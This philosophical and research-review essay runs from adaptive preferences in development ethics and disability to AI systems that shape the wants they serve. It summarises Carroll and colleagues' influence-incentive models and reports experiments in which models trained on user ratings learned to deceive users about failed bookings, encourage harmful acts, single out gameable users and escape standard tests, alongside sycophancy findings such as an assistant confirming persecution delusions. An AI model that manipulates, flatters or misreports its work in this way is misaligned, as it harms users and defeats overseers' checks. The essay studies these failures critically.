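Outsiders can easily conclude that someone's preferences have adapted to limited options when they haven't. *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a 2011 book by the philosopher Serene Khader that describes three ways of making this mistake. Outsiders may take someone's choice as a sign of what she wants most, when it shows only which of the available options she finds least bad. They may overlook a trade-off that circumstances have forced on her. Or they may fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to another culture. Khader gives the example of a woman who risks HIV infection rather than anger her husband. She wants to be safe from HIV, but she also needs his income and fears his violence.

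Khader thinks some such preferences are unsound. She calls a person's preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, they formed it in conditions that were bad for their flourishing, and they might give it up after scrutinising it in better conditions. She denies that people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy or generally can't see what is good for them. They usually want many good things for themselves and fail to want a few. So she thinks development workers who suspect that a preference is adaptive should discuss it with the people who hold it and look for a remedy with them. She admits that this doesn't settle what to do about people who still don't want to flourish after the discussion. Khader also holds that a choice can be rational even when an adaptive preference motivates it. In such cases, she thinks helpers should change the person's conditions and leave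 the preference alone. The reviewer asks why such a preference should be called adaptive, since nothing is wrong with it and the person has simply chosen under bad conditions.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) uses a similar point to defend preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare. Poor women who put up with their circumstances may still prefer better ones, even if they don't pursue them or think about them much. On that view, they are badly off by their own preferences, and showing this doesn't require a list of capabilities. The argument works for the woman who risks HIV because she fears her husband, but less well for Ruth, who really has stopped wanting the degree.

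People with disabilities have particular reason to worry about outsiders who explain away their contentment. Albrecht and Devlieger (1999), in *The disability paradox*, interviewed 153 people with disabilities. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent reported a good or excellent quality of life, though most observers would have expected their lives to be undesirable. In the British study *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, over 70 per cent of stroke survivors rated their own health as good or excellent, though most of these survivors still had some disability.

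One explanation is that people with disabilities use the scale differently, so that "good" means good for someone in their condition. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* accepts that this happens but cites research suggesting that it can't be the main reason for the gap. Healthy people also misjudge what life with a disability would be like. They think about the parts of life that would change, forget the rest, and underestimate how well people adapt, so much of the error may be theirs.

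Disability can still make people's lives worse. *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life*, an Australian study, cites earlier work in which people's wellbeing fell after they became disabled, sometimes for the long term. *Health and Socio-Demographic Factors Affecting Happiness Among Korean Adults* cites evidence that disabled people are significantly less happy and less satisfied with their lives than others. Both findings are consistent with the interviews, because most people in a group can rate their lives as good even when the group's average is lower than other people's.

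It's also uncertain what the ratings measure. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with the motor neurone disease ALS living with a feeding tube, found that when asked about their quality of life, they named the good things they still had and didn't weigh them against the bad. Someone's answer of this kind is good evidence of what she values in her life, but she hasn't compared that life with the one she would have had without the disease.

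Stramondo (2021) argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that we can't make a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives, whether we define adaptive preferences by a lack of autonomy or by harm to wellbeing. A helper who discounts someone's contentment therefore needs a reason specific to that person, rather than the fact that the helper would hate to be in her position.

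### Three tests of the same choice

Elster tests a preference by its causal history and Nussbaum by its content. In 2009 the philosopher Donald Bruckner proposed another test, which is whether the person endorses her preference when she reflects on it. He thinks many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are entirely rational and worth pursuing. What was available usually influences people's tastes in food and their choice of career, and hardly anyone thinks worse of them for that.

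We can compare the tests using three versions of Ruth. The first drifted into preferring the garage. The second made the best of losing the degree by deliberately learning to love engines. The third, whose family forbids her to earn money, deliberately taught herself to prefer depending on her brother.

| Test | Drifted into preferring the garage | Taught herself to prefer the garage | Taught herself to prefer dependence |
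|---|---|---|---|
| Causal history | Suspect | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Content | Acceptable | Acceptable | Suspect |
| Endorsement on reflection | Depends on her answer | Acceptable if she still endorses it | Acceptable if she still endorses it |

The history test seems too strict about the Ruth who drifted, because the work she ended up in may suit her perfectly. It also seems too lenient about the Ruth who taught herself to prefer dependence, because deliberately adjusting to an oppressive family doesn't make it harmless.

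Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, rejects this kind of test. He argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are objectionable, it can't be because they are adaptive, though he doesn't say whether they are objectionable. Suppose Ruth has a rich cousin who could always have gone to university and has always preferred to work in the garage. If there is nothing wrong with the cousin's preference, it is hard to see why the same preference should count for less in Ruth's case. And if working in a garage wastes Ruth's talent, it may waste her cousin's just as much.

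*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some of these preferences involve a particular error, in which people change the meaning of their own reasons. Ruth might have wanted the degree because she wanted "challenging" work, by which she meant designing things nobody had built before. Now she calls the garage challenging and means that the days are long. She still gives the same reason for her choice, but the word no longer refers to what she used to care about. This complaint is more precise than Elster's, but Ruth's change might not be an error, since she could have learned something about what challenging work is.

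Dorsey seems right that Ruth's history doesn't make her preference defective. But her history does give a helper some reason to think that she would rank the degree first again if she believed she could have it. There is no such reason in her cousin's case. The sensible response is to tell Ruth about the bursary and see whether her ranking changes, rather than give her preference less weight.

Asking Ruth to reflect is the most respectful way to check. A friend could point out that she began to complain about engineers soon after her father lost his job. If she laughs and says she likes the garage anyway, the friend should believe her. If the thought upsets her, she may want to reconsider. It is hard to say how much reflection is enough, because Ruth could endorse almost anything after a moment's thought, but requiring full information about every life she might have led would raise the same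 difficulties as ideal selves.

Reflection is also least reliable where deprivation is worst. A widow who has eaten last all her life might sincerely endorse doing so, and so might the Ruth who depends on her brother. Only the content test flags these cases, and it relies on someone else's view of what people need. That seems acceptable for food, safety from violence and the ability to leave, which few people reject once they have had them. It is much harder to defend for degrees and careers. A preference that fails the test gives others a reason to provide the missing option, but it doesn't show that they may force anyone to take it.

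### Wants that an AI has helped to create

Like limited options, AI systems could shape people's preferences without their noticing. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, considers an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. In such an economy, an AI system could become very good at satisfying wants that it had helped to create, intensify or narrow. It might learn which moods keep people using a product, tailor its persuasion to each person and make the product psychologically hard to leave. An AI acting for someone could also pursue her stated goal while gradually making her less able to change it.

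Ruan argues that satisfying an induced preference is not the same as flourishing, which she associates with commitments that are informed, endorsed on reflection and open to revision. She would measure economic value by how much something adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. Price, profit and satisfied preferences would be only partial evidence of that value, and gains in convenience could not make up for losing basic health or autonomy.

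This claim would be too broad if it were only about how a preference was caused. The Indian videos also induced preferences, and so does a teacher who gets a class interested in chess. Someone who comes to love chess this way can know what she is doing, endorse it and give it up whenever she likes, so an induced preference can meet all of Ruan's conditions. Her claim is best read as saying that satisfying a preference doesn't guarantee flourishing. That is correct, but it applies to preferences of any origin. Ruth's taste for the garage could fail the same conditions even though nobody set out to induce it.

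The content test identifies some of the harmful cases, such as a product that leaves its users short of sleep and friends. Their satisfaction with the product is no more reassuring than the widows' satisfaction with their health. The test is of little help when an AI steers Ruth from one decent career to another because the second is easier to arrange.

Endorsement on reflection should help there, but an AI that can change what Ruth wants may also be able to change whether she approves of wanting it. An AI whose reward depends on her satisfaction gains from that approval, whereas her family's money troubles didn't depend on whether she approved of the garage. Ruan's condition that commitments stay open to revision is therefore the most valuable part of her account, because others can partly check it without relying on Ruth's opinion. They can see whether Ruth still hears about other careers,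 whether she could switch without losing much, and whether people who stop using the assistant for a month come back wanting the same things.

Ruan deliberately offers no formula, leaving the dimensions of flourishing, their weights and the minimum thresholds to public procedures in which the people affected take part. This avoids handing the decision to an AI developer, but Robeyns's warning about lists that people draw up together still applies. If an AI has already narrowed what the participants want, they may leave out the capabilities they have lost. The harm is also harder to detect than in Sen's survey, where doctors could compare what the widows said with how malnourished they were. Nobody has an equally simple way to measure how far an AI has narrowed someone's ambitions, though *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024)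 models mathematically when an AI would have an incentive to narrow them.

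## When the AI can change the preferences it serves

In an assistance game, what the human wants stays the same from start to finish. Carroll and colleagues built a model without that assumption. At each step the world is in some state, s, and the person is in some state of mind, θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges the AI's behaviour, including her beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action, a. The world and the person's mind may then both change, with probabilities that depend on the action:

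(s, θ) and a → (s′, θ′)

Each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ, which scores the AI's actions as the person would score them in that state of mind. It also scores actions taken when the person is in a different state of mind, because people have views about how others should treat them after they change. Suppose a woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food. Months later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Her two reward functions score the order differently, and the model doesn't specify which one the assistant should use.

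The assistant may have helped change her mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she made the original request.

To say that the AI influenced her, we need a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use an AI that does nothing. With that AI, her state of mind could follow one or more possible courses, each with some probability. A policy influences her if it changes those probabilities. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that best achieves it influences her.

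On this definition, influence need not be bad or planned. A tutor whose pupils come to like maths influences them. A system with an incentive to influence people may not act on it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system may have too little data or training to find the manipulative policy. A system can also pick up manipulative habits from the text it learns to imitate, which an analysis of its objective alone would miss.

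### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Bob uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. His scores for each step are:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob never wants to see this material, even at times when he would believe it, whereas converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to stop believing it, so no policy is best by both reward functions.

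Suppose the AI maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, in whatever state of mind he is in when the AI acts. Original Bob scores the first conspiracy theory and converted Bob scores the rest:

| Steps | Always show them | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |

With three or more steps, the AI converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that many recommender systems have roughly this objective. Their developers train them to maximise engagement over time, and each click reflects what the user wants when clicking.

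Someone who accepts the result and concludes that Bob gains is assuming that converted Bob's +100 and original Bob's −100 are on the same scale, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that. If original Bob knew how the AI would add up the scores, he could score the first conspiracy theory at −10,000 to protect himself. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and so on without end.

Another of their examples is more damaging, because the person wants the AI to do nothing in both states of mind:

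| | Do nothing | Influence her |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

Over two steps, doing nothing scores 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing her first and then doing nothing scores 0 + 25 = 25. The AI therefore changes her, against the wishes of both her original and her changed self, because the changed self rates everything higher. Parfit used the example of an addictive drug to show the same fault in adding up satisfied desires.

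Exactly the same numbers as Bob's can describe a more benign case. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energised, or do nothing. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100, but once energised she scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she won't want it. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on these numbers can do both. The designer also has to judge which changes in preferences are acceptable.

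### Why a shorter horizon is not a cure

Carroll and colleagues prove that long horizons create influence incentives under fairly weak conditions. Their theorem covers a person with two possible sets of preferences, in a world with a finite number of states where nothing happens by chance. The AI can change her preferences but can't change them back. The result depends on two long-run averages of the AI's score per step: the average it could earn after changing her, judged by her new preferences, and the best average it could earn without changing her, judged by her original ones. If the first is higher by some fixed margin, then with a long enough horizon every best policy changes her.

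This happens because the AI is penalized once for changing her but benefits at every later step. Suppose an assistant could persuade the student with the video game to stop caring about exams. The persuasion annoys her, and the assistant loses 1,000 points. Afterwards she is slightly easier to please and scores it 1 point higher in every conversation. The assistant makes up the loss after 1,000 conversations and gains from each one after that.

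A developer might therefore want an AI that looks only one step ahead. It would leave original Bob alone, because it would count the −100 and none of the later rewards. But some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. A misleading headline gets more engagement than real news on the day, then leaves the reader disillusioned with everything else the system recommends. A system that looks one step ahead chooses the headline, while one that looks further ahead mostly chooses the news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to get people addicted, which it couldn't do in a single step.

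It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. Although the system picked one video at a time, the watch time it predicted depended on the videos that came later. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on data from its latest version, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session, without anyone programming it to plan ahead.

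### Initial, final and natural preferences

Since no choice of horizon removes every influence incentive, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that differ mainly in whose preferences count. Two use the person's current preferences, either added up over time, as in Bob's case, or taken one step at a time.

If the AI scores everything by the preferences Bob started with, it leaves him alone as long as he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, the AI keeps him one. If he drifts back to normal by chance, it converts him again, whatever he now says. Updating the AI's record of his preferences might not help, because as long as he remains converted he will ask for more of the same. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a milder version of this problem, in which an assistant that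 follows a user's past preferences goes out of date as the user and society change.

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also change them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He hasn't pursued it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. A life of poetry is best by his initial preferences, so the assistant encourages him and never stops. Once Derek is a poet, he can't stand it, and he scores every further step at −10. The assistant had no reason to make him dislike poetry, but it encouraged him into a life that changed his preferences.

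People often understand their lives better when they look back, which is a reason to serve their final preferences. But an AI that does so is even freer to change what people want than one that serves current preferences. It would convert Bob even with only one step left, because original Bob gives it +10 if it does nothing, while converted Bob gives it +100 for showing him a conspiracy theory. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. An answer that persuades the rater it is good is therefore rated as highly as one that actually is.

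The AI could instead use the preferences Bob would have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing. His tastes could then develop in their own way, and the AI would follow them. Derek's case is again the difficulty. Without the assistant, he would have kept wanting to be a poet but written nothing, so an assistant that followed his natural preferences would still push him into writing.

A stricter version rules out any policy that alters the natural course of a person's preferences, and has the AI serve her current preferences within that limit. This protects both Bob and Derek. But it would also stop a tutor from getting a child interested in history, and in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, it prevents the AI from doing anything.

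### A fixed standard of what is good

The "privileged" objective uses one reward function, fixed in advance, however the person's preferences change. It is the formal counterpart of a welfare standard. Carroll and colleagues count Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as an example, along with attempts to correct people's choices for known biases.

With a fixed standard, the AI can't improve its results by lowering the person's demands. An assistant that aims at the student's satisfaction might do better by persuading her that exams don't matter, but this wouldn't help an assistant that aims at what she learns, and would probably make its results worse.

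But somebody has to choose the standard, and the model doesn't restrict the choice. The AI leaves Bob alone if the designer privileges original Bob's reward function, and converts him if the designer privileges converted Bob's. A fixed standard can also lead an AI to change people as a means to something else. Suppose Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for, so he aims for two and drinks one. If the standard is that people should drink two units, an AI could meet it perfectly by frightening Charlie about dehydration until he aims for three and drinks two. His score for his own situation would fall from −1, for missing his target by a little, to −5, because he would still be missing it and would be anxious too.

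Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is rather implausible, though a frightening health campaign works in a similar way. The example also depends on a limitation of their model, in which a reward function can score what happens in the world and what the AI does, but can't directly score a change in the person's mind. A proper welfare standard would count Charlie's anxiety against the AI, but the AI's designers would have to anticipate that anxiety and whatever else the AI might do to him to reach two units of water.

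How much a welfare standard protects people from influence depends on the theory of welfare behind it. If hedonism is true, a person who becomes easier to please is better off, so the AI has good reason to make her easier to please. On a desire theory, what is good for Bob depends on what he wants, so there may be no fixed standard, and the designer must again choose between his initial, current and final preferences. An objective list theory gives the firmest protection. If knowledge is good for the student whether or not she wants it, no AI can make ignorance good for her by getting her to like it. But if she never cared about knowledge, the same theory gives the AI a reason to try to change her preferences.

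### Approval from every possible self

Under the most cautious of the eight objectives, a policy is acceptable only if every reward function the person might come to have scores it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the acceptable policies, the AI picks one whose score it can't raise under one of these reward functions without lowering it under another.

This sometimes allows the AI to be useful. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could talk them into either. Whichever career Taylor chooses, they will later think it was the better choice. But before and after either choice, Taylor would agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

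Usually at least one of a person's possible selves objects. Original Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories, as he should. But tired Diana has a veto too, so her trainer may never nudge her, even if she would be grateful an hour later. Selves who would exist only if the AI created them also get a veto. A more persuasive AI could turn Diana into a greater variety of people, each with a veto, so the rule tends to allow an AI less as its power over people grows. That may be desirable. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes the test, developers should reconsider building the system.

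The table gives the best policy for each objective when Bob and Derek start with their original preferences, Diana is tired, and the AI has several steps left.

| Whose preferences count | Bob | Derek | Headlines | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, added up over time | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Mostly news | Nudges her |
| Current, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
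| Initial | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Final | Converts him | Makes him a poet | News | Nudges her |
| Natural | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Current, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
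| Every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News | Leaves her alone |

Apart from the privileged objective, only the two strictest objectives treat Bob, Derek and the newsreader acceptably, and neither of those two would ever get Diana off the couch. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from how people manage, without any theory, to help friends whose preferences change. This is fair, but a friend isn't trying to maximise a score and doesn't have millions of conversations in which to find out what raises it.

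### What models learn from users' ratings

All of this is theory about ideal policies, which a trained system might never find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what models learn when their reward comes from users. They retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, in rounds, towards answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users.

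They used four settings. In one, users confided in the model as if it were a therapist, and some wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model learned to encourage those users. In another, it tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of travelling. In a third, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with them however extreme their views were.

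The fourth setting is closest to Bob's case, because the model got its reward by first changing the person who would give it. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that the setup is unrealistic, since few people are so consistently happy after a bad decision.

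The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings, and it also appeared in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2 per cent of users "gameable", meaning they would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to fix this, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model went from lying about bookings to more subtly steering people away from making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often detected no problem with the manipulative models. Models with the extra safety training did better on these tests, but in the therapy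 setting they were about as harmful as models without it.

Williams and colleagues also let a model from the therapy setting write out its reasoning. It almost always justified harmful answers by appealing to the user's wellbeing, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so this is weak evidence about its motives. But the result does mean that nobody should trust a welfare-promoting assistant just because its reasoning expresses concern for the user.

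These experiments mostly tested whether models would exploit what users already like to hear, rather than whether they would change what users want. The conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become more harmful. The users were also simulated, though the problem could arise even if only 2 per cent of real users behaved like them.

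Later work has found similar pressures. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) trained models with gameable users of the same kind. When users wanted encouragement, models received less reward for hedging or deflecting and more for asking questions. Earlier safety training made the results better in some settings and worse in others, depending on the setting's design.

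Developers who use signals from real users have run into milder forms of the problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial chat models whose developers tried to predict which answers would get a thumbs-up or keep the user talking. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so a model could get approval by flattery. Users also rarely rated clarifying questions, so the predictions favoured long answers instead. The developers decided not to train directly on these signals and use them only to help rank possible answers. Han and colleagues did train on positive reactions from live users in 2025. According to *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), they reported a gain with users but also pressure towards reward hacking, in which a model raises its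 score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

Looking at whole conversations doesn't solve this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model over many turns with simulated users. The reward model's score kept rising, but results on MindEval, a separate test of mental health conversations, improved at first and then got worse. The trained model had picked up habits that the reward model scored highly, such as asking several questions at once. Some of these habits had also appeared in training on single replies. Penalizing such habits as they emerged helped.

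There is much less evidence about lasting changes in what people want. In a randomised study before the 2018 American elections, people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater wellbeing. So a platform can affect its users' attitudes, but the study doesn't show whether its algorithms had learned to do so because they were rewarded for it. Anderson and colleagues cite a press account of a user whose speculative late-night chat with an assistant turned into an obsession that lasted for days, while his sleep and eating suffered. The assistant kept reinforcing his sense of progress and urgency. This looks much like Bob's story, but a single case can't show that training on users' approval was the cause.

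### A budget for changing people

If an AI that talks to people every day can't avoid influencing them, designers could limit the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people largely form their preferences by interacting with the world, including the tools they use. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants, through practical goals and a sense of identity, to abstract values. They would let an AI pursue a person's wellbeing only within limits on how it changes these layers.

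One of the limits is a budget. At each time t, compare the person's expected preferences with the AI to her expected preferences under some baseline, and call the distance between them the gap. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

gap(0) + gap(1) + … + gap(T) ≤ B

gap(t) ≤ δ at every time t

B is the total budget for the gaps, and δ is the cap on any single gap. Suppose a woman's interest in long novels is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and would stay there under the baseline. She starts using an app that recommends short videos, and her interest falls to 5, then 4, then 3 over three months. The gaps from the baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6. The app exceeds the total budget if B is 5, and it exceeds the cap in the third month if δ is 2.

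The formula has some odd consequences. A permanent change counts against the budget again every month, so a tutor who gives a pupil a lifelong love of chess does worse than one whose pupil soon loses interest. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits how far a person can be from the baseline at any time. Someone who drifts 3 points over twenty years exceeds a cap of 2, just as the novel reader did. The formula can also miss large changes because it compares expected preferences. If an AI is equally likely to push a voter 3 points to the left or 3 points to the right, her expected position doesn't change and the gap is zero. None of these faults seems reason enough to abandon the formula. A cap on how much the gap grows in one step would limit speed, and comparing the full range of possible outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do, would detect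 the change in the voter's preferences.

A budget alone also doesn't distinguish Bob from Diana, since the AI would change both by the same amount. Another of Kanwal and Tran's limits does, because it forbids the AI from increasing a person's factual errors about things that shape what she wants. Conspiracy theories would presumably increase Bob's errors, while a nudge to exercise leaves Diana's beliefs about the world as accurate as before. This is a good reason to treat them differently, because it depends on facts rather than on anyone's idea of a good life. The limit doesn't cover everything, since an AI could make someone vain or listless without telling her anything false.

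Kanwal and Tran would also require that the person endorse the result when she looks back on it. Converted Bob would endorse it, so this test has the same weakness as scoring everything by final preferences. Under their remaining limits, the AI should not set a person's layers of preference against one another, and should keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. They present this as a sketch, without experiments, and leave others to work out the size of the budget and how to measure preferences.

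The hardest question Carroll and colleagues leave open is which baseline to use. The simplest baseline is the person as she was at the start, but people change anyway, and a reader who learns something from the news hasn't been harmed. Comparing her with how she would have been if the AI had done nothing avoids this problem, but it isn't always clear what doing nothing means, since a recommender has to put something at the top of the page. In the clickbait example, they treat real news as the default because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

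A baseline without the AI can also be a bad one. If a man is becoming addicted to a drug, an AI that helps him stop moves him far from where he was heading and may exceed its budget, while an AI that does nothing uses none of it. Kanwal and Tran accept that their baseline of no intervention fails in such cases, as it does for preferences formed under discrimination or violence. For education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor. This is sensible, but tutors differ, and choosing one as the standard requires deciding how a good teacher should influence a child.

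## What users prefer, what does them good, and what developers instruct

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who had imagined telling an AI how to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of them, while each other value was requested by fewer than a quarter. They meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some to hear unpopular views. They also disagreed about how human-like an AI should be and how strict its guardrails should be.

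These are stated preferences, and most people gave them without much thought. Developers also learn from ratings of actual answers, which often favour an assistant that agrees with the user. Several recent studies compare what users like with some measure of whether it did them good.

### Advice after an argument

An AI is sycophantic if it tends to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 per cent of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of plans that would harm someone or break the law, such as forging a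 former supervisor's signature on a document.

Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real conflict and discuss it with an AI for eight turns. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that disapproved. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 per cent higher, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again.

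In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined they had written one of four posts like those on the forum. The effects on their judgement were larger, and a friendlier tone did not change these effects. Participants trusted the advice less when they believed it came from an AI rather than a person, but it influenced them just as much.

Users therefore preferred the assistant that made them less willing to repair a relationship. It is less clear whether that assistant made them worse off. Nobody independent had judged the 800 real conflicts, and someone whose friend has treated her badly may be better off not apologising. Making amends also benefits the friend, so willingness to apologise is partly a measure of what is good for somebody else. Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow up to see who apologised or which friendships survived.

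The experiments also had no neutral condition, because the researchers found that people often took a neutral answer as approval. Some of the 1-point gap between approval and disapproval may come from the disapproving model talking people out of a reasonable view of their own behaviour. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of a mistake, because the forum had agreed that the author was wrong, but the participants had nothing at stake in them.

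### Conversations that people regretted

Anthropic can see how users rate real conversations with its AI assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude classify 1.5 million of these conversations from one week in December 2025 to find those that might lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. This is closer to a test of informed preferences than of welfare, because it judges people by their own values rather than by a theory of the good life.

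Conversations with a severe risk of false beliefs made up 0.076 per cent of the total, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In some of the worst cases, the assistant used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

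Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of the three risks got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't theirs. Some of these users had sent a message that the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

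What users preferred matched what was good for them when they noticed the harm. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the signs that someone had acted against her values. The contrast with false beliefs still matters for training. An assistant trained only on these ratings would probably write fewer messages that people regret but confirm more of their delusions, because a man who has come to believe that his family is spying on him doesn't give a thumbs-down to the assistant that agreed with him.

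The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant. Also, not every risky conversation is harmful. Someone who hates writing may be happy to let an assistant draft all her messages. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

Developers don't usually train on thumbs-up ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. The chosen answers took over the user's judgement about as often as answers picked at random. The reward model didn't favour such answers, as users apparently did, but it didn't discourage them either.

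### Wanting an assistant more and liking it less

A rating at the end of one conversation can't show how someone will feel about an assistant after a month. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. By adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity, the researchers produced versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm ones joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to build a relationship. Each participant talked to the same version throughout.

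In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. A developer who compared the versions only in the first session would have overestimated the lasting advantage of warmth almost threefold.

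By contrast, the warm versions increased attachment. People who talked to them felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having AI companions in future. At the end of the study, 44 per cent of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI.

The warm versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded too. After four weeks, Kirk and colleagues found no difference in emotional or social health between people who had used warm and cold versions. The estimated effect on emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), which makes a large average effect very unlikely, although some people's health could have improved while others' worsened. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month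 with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

If wanting to return to an assistant counts as preferring it, that preference was a poor guide to benefit. People's judgements of helpfulness were a better guide. They rated the warm and cold versions as equally helpful throughout, which fits the results on health. But asking users whether an answer helped, instead of whether they liked it, may not be enough, since Cheng's participants rated the sycophantic model higher for quality and were also more willing to return to it.

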